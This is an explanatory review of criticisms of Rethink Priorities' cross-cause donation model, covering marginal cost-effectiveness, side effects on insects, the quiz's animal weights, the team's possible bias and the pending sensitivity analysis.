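Thorstad and Chappell disagree about this assumption, which the model uses as its standard case. If the researchers gave some credence to constant risk, Sentinel Bio's neutral score would fall only in proportion to that credence, as Chappell's argument implies, so the ranking on that worldview would not change. Duffy also suggested shrinking the estimate for each future year towards a prior, with a heavier discount for the millionth year than for the 501st. This version of Karnofsky's correction might have a larger effect, depending on how fast the discount grows.

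Vasco Grilo, another commenter, raised a related question of consistency, because the model leaves out the effect of cage-free campaigns on soil insects. These campaigns change how much feed farmers buy, and therefore how much land they use and how many ants and termites live in the soil. Grilo estimates that the effect on these insects is larger than the effect on the hens, but he does not know whether it is good or bad.

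Duffy answered that the team had no framework for including such side effects fairly across all the funds. Grilo pointed out that the model does include effects more than 500 years away, which are also extremely uncertain. Nick Laing, a regular critic of Rethink Priorities' work on animals, thought it would be better to leave out both. Duffy thought the two cases differed because researchers have published methods for estimating extinction risk and mostly agree that extinction would be bad, while nobody knows even the direction of the effect on soil animals.

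That is a fair reason to treat the two differently in a first version, but a weaker reason to expect that the omission does not matter. Cage-free campaigns could score badly under a worldview that multiplies losses by five if the model included a large, uncertain effect on insects. Davis wants to add side effects eventually without letting the most uncertain ones decide everything.

### Past averages and the next dollar

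Several of the model's estimates use the average effect of past spending when they should use the effect of the next dollar. The hens-per-dollar figure is still based partly on such an average.

Rethink Priorities estimated GiveWell's marginal cost-effectiveness from the average value of the grants GiveWell made in 2025. A commenter pointed out that GiveWell expects to fund programmes all the way down to its bar, so the next dollar does about as much good as the bar requires, which is less than the average. Duffy accepted that the model had probably overstated GiveWell's marginal cost-effectiveness. She said the team would look into it before making more grants, but declined to guess how the split would change.

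In the walkthrough data, the correction would change nothing on the neutral worldview, because GiveWell gets no money there. On the sceptical worldview, the lead exposure fund scores 16,994 and GiveWell 19,796, so cutting GiveWell's score by more than about 14% would put the lead fund first. Much of the money might then move from GiveWell to the lead fund, with little change in the total for global health, unless the lead fund's estimate also needs a cut.

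### The lowest weights for animals

Grilo also objected to the first question of the Donor Compass quiz, which asks how much animal welfare should count. One answer gives animals zero weight, and the next lowest gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's weight. If moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons, a shrimp's weight is about a millionth of a human's, a thousand times lower than the quiz's lowest nonzero option. People who hold this view, or one close to it, have to choose between ignoring animals completely and counting them far more than they think is right.

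Davis replied that the quiz is a simplification, that early testers had wanted it simple, and that people with detailed opinions should use the advanced mode. He agreed that more options at the low end could be valuable.

For some people the missing answer makes little practical difference. A donor who weights animals by neuron count would mostly fund global health anyway, which is what the "only humans matter" answer recommends. The larger risk is that someone reluctant to call animals worthless picks the next answer up and gets a split that their beliefs do not support. This complaint applies only to the quiz, because the fund's own worldviews include a wide range of weights. However, Rethink Priorities says that small changes to the weights for invertebrates can shift a good deal of the money for animals, because invertebrates are so numerous.

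### Who chose the numbers

Laing's main concern was who built the model. He asked Claude, an AI system, to rank the research team by their past work and interests. It found that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Laing called the work impressive, but said a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions needs a team with more varied starting opinions. He gave the example of economics, where Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman both did excellent work but often reached opposite conclusions.

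Davis answered that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis himself had started a global health charity and managed an animal welfare fund. He thought no organisation in the movement was unbiased, including his own. He said that publishing the inputs was the best protection against bias, and that critics should therefore point to the numbers they think are wrong. He also reported that some people who work on catastrophic risks find the team too friendly to animals, while some in animal welfare and some in global health think it favours the other two fields.

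Laing replied that he was asking about people and did not want to move the discussion to the method. He thought Rethink Priorities usually answered criticism with polite refutation and rarely made changes in response. Davis apologised for coming across as defensive and pointed to his answer about the 40% discount, where he had admitted the number was shaky.

A count of past jobs cannot show that any particular input is wrong. But critics can only identify wrong numbers where there is a right number to compare them with, and there is none for the credence in a clueless worldview or in Nash bargaining. The one clear overstatement the team has accepted favoured GiveWell. This is some evidence against a consistent tilt away from global health, but it is only one case.

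A more concrete concern is that Rethink Priorities has received grants or paid research work from the organisations behind seven of the eight funds, all except Sentinel Bio. It discloses this, says it has no part in their grant decisions, and charges no fee for managing the Cross-Cause Fund.

### How far the split could move

The best way to settle many of these disputes would be to change each input in turn and report how the split changes. Duffy said in May 2026 that a detailed sensitivity analysis would come soon, and Rethink Priorities still lists it as in preparation. The published evidence is limited to Davis's test of the AI discount, the walkthrough's comparisons, and a general statement that beliefs about animals, risk and cluelessness matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness.

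The organisation says that many nearby splits are probably "just as defensible" as the one it publishes, and that it publishes only one because a fund has to send each dollar somewhere. That is reasonable when the differences are small. But in one worked example, a change of one percentage point in credence moves the whole budget, and donors cannot tell how close the real split is to such a jump until the analysis is published. Averaging several methods should make these jumps smaller, because each method controls only its own share of the money.
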